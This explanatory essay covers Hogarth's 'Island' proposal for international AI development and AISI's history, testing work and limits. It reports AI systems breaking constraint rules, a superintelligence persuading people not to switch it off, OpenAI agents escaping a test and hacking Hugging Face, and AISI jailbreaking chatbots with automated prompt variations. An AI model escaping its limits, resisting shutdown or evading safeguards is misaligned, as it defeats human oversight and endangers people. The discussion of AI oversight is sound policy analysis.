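Researchers do not even agree on what they would be proving. The Institute for Law & AI quotes two critics, Kaushik and Korda, who point out that the Manhattan Project had a single goal, while in AI safety "ten thousand researchers have ten thousand different ideas" of what to aim for. In *Keep the Future Human*, a later essay, Aguirre suggests a more modest standard. Developers would estimate the probability of each kind of failure, justify the estimate, and formally prove particular properties, such as that a person can shut the system down.

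Engineers can already prove such things about ordinary software, and a proof that the off switch works would be valuable. But a proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to write down. The catalyst in Hogarth's ocean example could have been correctly proved non-toxic and harmless to fish.

An Island might therefore hold a very capable system for years without any way to approve it. Hausenloy and colleagues would accept the wait, but governments that had given up their own projects for a share of the benefits might be less patient.

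In the meantime, safety would depend on isolation, which could fail. Rendall and colleagues point to evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them, and cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A purpose-built site with no outside connection would be harder to break out of, but the systems inside would be stronger, and the people running the site could make mistakes. For the work to be useful, the staff would also have to talk to the AI and carry its results out. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a superintelligence might persuade people not to switch it off.

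### Who would control the Island?

Hogarth was angry that a few companies were deciding for everyone. The Island would replace them with a single institution, the only one legally allowed to develop the most powerful technology in the world, so a lot would depend on who ran it.

At Cern, each member state has one vote in a council that normally decides by simple majority, which stops any one country from dominating. The United States and China would probably insist on vetoes rather than let a majority of smaller states decide when to release a God-like AI. Either country could then block the release of a safe system.

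*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists Hogarth's essay among the sources of the "CERN for AI" idea and argues that an international project would raise fewer doubts about its legitimacy than a corporate or national one, especially if its members were democratically accountable and came from every region. If the Island included China, not all its members would be democratically accountable, but excluding China would leave out the main rival.

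Secrecy makes oversight even harder. Hausenloy and colleagues want many countries to join the ban but few people to see the most advanced research, so most members would have to trust a small group of vetted scientists. Howard, another critic the Institute for Law & AI discusses, fears that centralised control would mostly benefit the labs that are already powerful and anyone willing to steal from them. Since Hogarth's plan starts by merging those labs, their leaders might well end up running the Island.

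Solving alignment would make this problem worse, because an AI that does what its owners want would give them enormous power, which an AI that no one can control would not. The Island would therefore need much better checks on its leaders if its research succeeded than if it failed.

### Limits without an Island

Several later proposals keep the limit on AI development but drop the shared laboratory. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

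Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, has a more detailed scheme. He would cap the computation used to train a model at 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times the estimate for GPT-4, and also cap how fast the model runs. The United States would start by asking companies that operate there or use American-made chips to stay below the cap. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and the other countries that can make advanced chips, and together they would set up an agency like the IAEA. Large clusters of chips would need regular permission to keep running and would report their use directly to the agency. The agency could lower the cap as algorithms improved, or raise it if developers could prove that their systems were safe.

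This plan requires less of rival states than the Island does. They have to stop at the same line, but they don't have to share a laboratory, its secrets or its profits, and companies can go on competing below the cap. It has the same detection problem, and an agency that can switch off the world's largest computers also has a good deal of power. It lacks a central team working on how to build God-like AI safely. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes both an inspectorate and a single international project, with large-scale chip imports allowed only for countries that accept inspection (Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI*).

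Another approach is to limit what AI can do instead of the computation behind it. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* calls for a treaty that sets red lines now and an inspectorate like the IAEA later. Companies that signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments have already agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. But those commitments are voluntary, and the post calls OpenAI's red line on AI that improves itself inadequate. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all publicly called for international oversight, and the post cites this as a strong argument for its plan.

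Limiting AI systems' capabilities makes sense in principle, because the danger comes from those capabilities and a cap on computation doesn't account for better algorithms. But such a limit requires measuring capabilities, and Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of them as imprecise and frequently off target.

If the test is poor, a lab could stay within the limit and still build a far more dangerous system. A better test might fix this, but companies also have no authority to inspect one another or to stop a competitor that refuses to sign. They would need governments for that.

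## What did Hogarth do in government after June 2023?

On 18 June 2023 the British government announced that Hogarth would chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce. The Taskforce later became AISI, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and advises ministers. AISI is far less ambitious than the Island, since companies still build the models and can release them regardless of the test results.

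### The appointment

The Taskforce started with £100 million. The government modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, the small team, led by a venture capitalist, that had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines, and promised it the same freedom to make decisions quickly. Hogarth would report directly to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and to the Technology Secretary. AI companies had also committed to give the Taskforce "early or priority access" to their models for safety research, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

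Hogarth's Taskforce had less leverage over companies than the Vaccine Taskforce did. Drug companies wanted the Vaccine Taskforce's money, whereas Hogarth's Taskforce wanted access to AI companies' models and had little to offer in return except free expert testing. The promise of access therefore mattered at least as much as the budget, but it was vague enough that a company could give "early" access to a model it had already decided to release.

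The Taskforce was supposed to do safety research, but also to build up Britain's own abilities in foundation models and help the country seize the "extraordinary opportunities" of AI. Hogarth had asked for both in his 2018 post. In practice safety became the priority, partly because Britain was about to host the first global summit on AI safety.

### Did the essay lead to the job?

Direct evidence that Hogarth's essay led to his appointment is hard to find, although the essay was widely read and came out only two months earlier. The announcement describes him as a leading authority on AI and mentions the State of AI Report, Songkick, Plural and a visiting professorship at University College London, but not the essay. This omission proves little, because the government was trying to attract AI companies and had an obvious reason not to publicise its new chair's accusation that they were endangering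 everyone. Hogarth's own statement in the announcement was much milder than the essay. He said that AI safety had been under-resourced while AI's capabilities accelerated, and did not mention slowing down.

Sunak traces AISI to a 2023 Downing Street meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that the pace of development surprised even them. The Star's report of his account does not mention the essay either. The dates also make it unlikely that the essay led to the Taskforce, because the government committed the £100 million in April 2023, the month the essay appeared, and officials had probably been planning it before then.

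The essay may still have helped Hogarth become chair. It showed ministers that he took the largest risks seriously just as they were looking for one. But he would have been a plausible candidate without it, because he was an investor who knew the labs' founders and had written about AI policy for five years.

### Selling the shares

Hogarth owned shares in several companies that the Taskforce might test or hire, including Anthropic. To deal with this, he agreed terms with the most senior civil servant at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department's document *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out those terms.

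He first had to give up investments directly related to the Taskforce's work. The department identified four: Anthropic, Stability AI, the alignment start-up Conjecture, and Lakera, which sells security software for AI systems. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although the department did not think it fell within the Taskforce's scope. Instead of selling his Stability AI shares, he arranged to receive no personal gain from them, though the register gives no details of how this works.

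The terms fixed the price of Hogarth's shares as of June 2023, when he became chair. Selling shares in a private company takes time, and his own decisions might have changed their value before the sale. For example, a good result in a government safety test could have made Anthropic more attractive to investors. If a stake was worth £100 in June 2023 and £150 when he sold it, he would get £100.

Hogarth also agreed to stay out of any decision to buy services from a company in which he had a financial interest, and not to share confidential information from the job with outside interests. He could keep working at Plural but could not take part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within AISI's scope. He could not have a direct economic interest in those companies, except as a minority passive investor in a fund.

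These terms are fairly strict, but the exception for funds means that Hogarth could still profit a little from a company AISI deals with. The register also omits some financial interests that he declared and the department judged irrelevant, so outsiders can't check that judgement.

### What did the sale cost him?

When Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, news sites reported that selling his stake had cost Hogarth at least $10 million. The figure seems to come from Hogarth himself, since two Greek articles attribute it to him. One of them, *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic για να δουλέψει στον Σούνακ* (Tzagkaraki, 2026), quotes him on the podcast The Amol Rajan Connection calling the sale a very expensive decision and adding that he had a mortgage. He had said almost the same in English in May 2026, in the interview that The Star published, but gave no number.

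The $10 million figure is plausible. Anthropic's value rose about 500-fold, from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to about $2 trillion when it went public. A stake that would have gained $10 million was therefore worth at least $20,000 in 2023, and probably somewhat more, because Anthropic has since issued new shares that diluted existing ones. This fits the essay, in which Hogarth describes his stake as small.

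Hogarth's sale of his Anthropic shares is good evidence against the suspicion that he warned about AI to make money from it. He gave up a large profit that he had good reason to expect, since he believed AI was about to become enormously powerful. Kornaraki (2026) reports in *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια* that he argued an official who oversees AI companies shouldn't have a financial interest in them.

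Others involved in British AI policy have since moved from government to industry. Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic after leaving office. The committee that reviewed the job agreed that he had made numerous decisions affecting the AI sector as Prime Minister, according to the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. Matt Clifford, the investor who had recommended Hogarth's 2018 post and later advised the Prime Minister on AI, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. The MP Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Hogarth's terms dealt with what he owned when he arrived, so they would not stop a company from offering an official a job later.

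### From Taskforce to institute

The Taskforce, which the government soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, had about five months to prepare for the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Shortly before the summit, the government published a paper on AI risks that included previously classified information. The Taskforce opened the event with demonstrations of what AI systems could do. The United States and China were among the 28 countries that signed a declaration that AI "poses significant risks". Getting both to sign was an achievement, given how little they agree on, but the declaration did not commit either country to any action.

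More important for Hogarth's work, nine leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release, and Sunak turned the Taskforce into a permanent body, AISI. The countries at the summit also commissioned an international report on the science of AI safety, with Yoshua Bengio as chair and support from AISI's staff.

In *AI Safety Institute* (2024), his third progress report, Hogarth wrote that AISI had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. He had recruited Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving, who led an AGI safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving is best known for "debate", a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge answers they couldn't check alone. Hogarth recalled that in July 2023 a potential recruit had doubted whether the Taskforce could ever hire someone like Irving.

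As his measure of success, Hogarth reported his researchers' combined years of experience with frontier AI, which rose from 150 to 168 between November 2023 and January 2024. This is an odd measure because it counts staff experience rather than findings, but it made some sense for a new body. Without expert staff, the government would have had to rely on AI companies' own claims about what their models could do.

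By June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to its website. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year. AISI pays most of its staff no more than £145,000, and The Star reported that many of them had turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies.

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth said that its focus "from the start has been on security". This was not quite right, because AISI had also looked at how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce social biases, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, and Hogarth's 2024 report had announced a research director for societal impacts. With the change, AISI moved further from the critics who wanted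 governments to concentrate on present harm.

AISI's work on the dangers that had worried Hogarth in the essay changed less. In 2026 AISI still studied whether AI systems could copy themselves, do their own AI research or evade attempts to control them. It also kept a programme on how AI influences people's views.

### What AISI can and cannot do

AISI spends much of its time trying to make models misbehave. In a test that The Star described, four researchers asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send thousands of variations of the question until the chatbot produced a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest model. AISI gives the results to the model's developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

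Other tests measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. One is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026 AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could do it much faster. It also tested Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first kept from the public because of its hacking abilities. No other government body outside the United States had access to it, and AISI published its findings within a week of Anthropic's announcement.

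AISI publishes research and testing software but keeps many of its results private. It also advises ministers and the security services. It cannot license a model, delay a release, order a company to stop training or require access to a model.

It is less clear how much AISI knows about how companies develop their models. AISI says on its website that it has "privileged access" to their development approaches, which seems to conflict with The Star's account of how little it learns about training. The companies decide what to share, and both accounts could be true if they explain their safety measures but keep their training methods secret.

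This arrangement has come under strain in two cases, which show that a company can disregard AISI's tests or avoid them. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, before their launch, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models beforehand. Three months later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

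### Who runs AISI now?

Hogarth was still chair in mid-2026 and probably still is. The official register, last updated in February 2025, lists his term as ending on 9 December 2025, but The Star called him chair in May 2026, as did AISI's website in June. The government presumably extended his term.

The people below Hogarth have changed. In August 2026 Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped to set up AISI, replaced Adam Beaumont as its director, and Beaumont went back to the intelligence agency GCHQ. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer and that the government had by then scrapped the department that founded the institute. In September Jade Leung gave up her full-time jobs as AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, for personal reasons, and became vice-chair. The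 Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) does not name the chair.

In de Zoete's first weeks, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet MPs and had then suggested a date when they were away (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). AISI appeared before the committee in October, on the same day as former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and representatives of four AI companies.

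### Should AISI have legal powers?

MPs have worried about AISI's access to models almost since it began. In May 2024 the Commons science committee praised AISI's recruitment but expressed "major concern" that AISI could not see developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. In reply, the government promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models and a basis in law for AISI, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, though these measures were partly meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary cooperation with developers.

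Progress on the promise then slowed. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Clark's answer, *AI Security Institute* (2025)). This makes sense for an AI that reads medical scans, which a medical regulator can assess, but less sense for a general-purpose model whose most dangerous uses fall under no single regulator.

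In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face. In early September Onwurah asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Later that month Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Byrne's committee only that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan's letter of 23 September 2026). In November the committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in Britain's approach, including the lack of a legal right to access models and the lack of a "power to stop".

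The right to access is easier to defend than a power to stop a release. Companies have promised access since 2023, so a law would mostly require them to keep that promise, and it would prevent them from withholding the models that most need testing. A power to stop a release would require Parliament to decide how much risk is acceptable. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so a rule against releasing models with such gaps would have blocked them all.

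Giving AISI regulatory powers also has drawbacks. Its researchers currently help companies find faults, and companies might share less with an inspector who could block a product. The biggest developers are American and could respond to a strict British law by launching elsewhere first. Ros Taylor's article for PoliticsHome, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026), describes AISI as being in a delicate position, keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments while calls for regulation grow.

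A power over releases would also come too late for some dangers, such as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face during a test. De Zoete and Burnikell raised a similar problem in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and the two directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A company could run such a system internally for months before needing permission to release it.

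Burnham read part of the letter to MPs on 30 November and proposed four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification, and using AI for good. The third comes closest to giving AISI what it lacks. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI labs. They could then examine a model during training, long before its release. He did not say whether they could stop it. He hopes to agree a compact on AI when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, but accepted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit that November.
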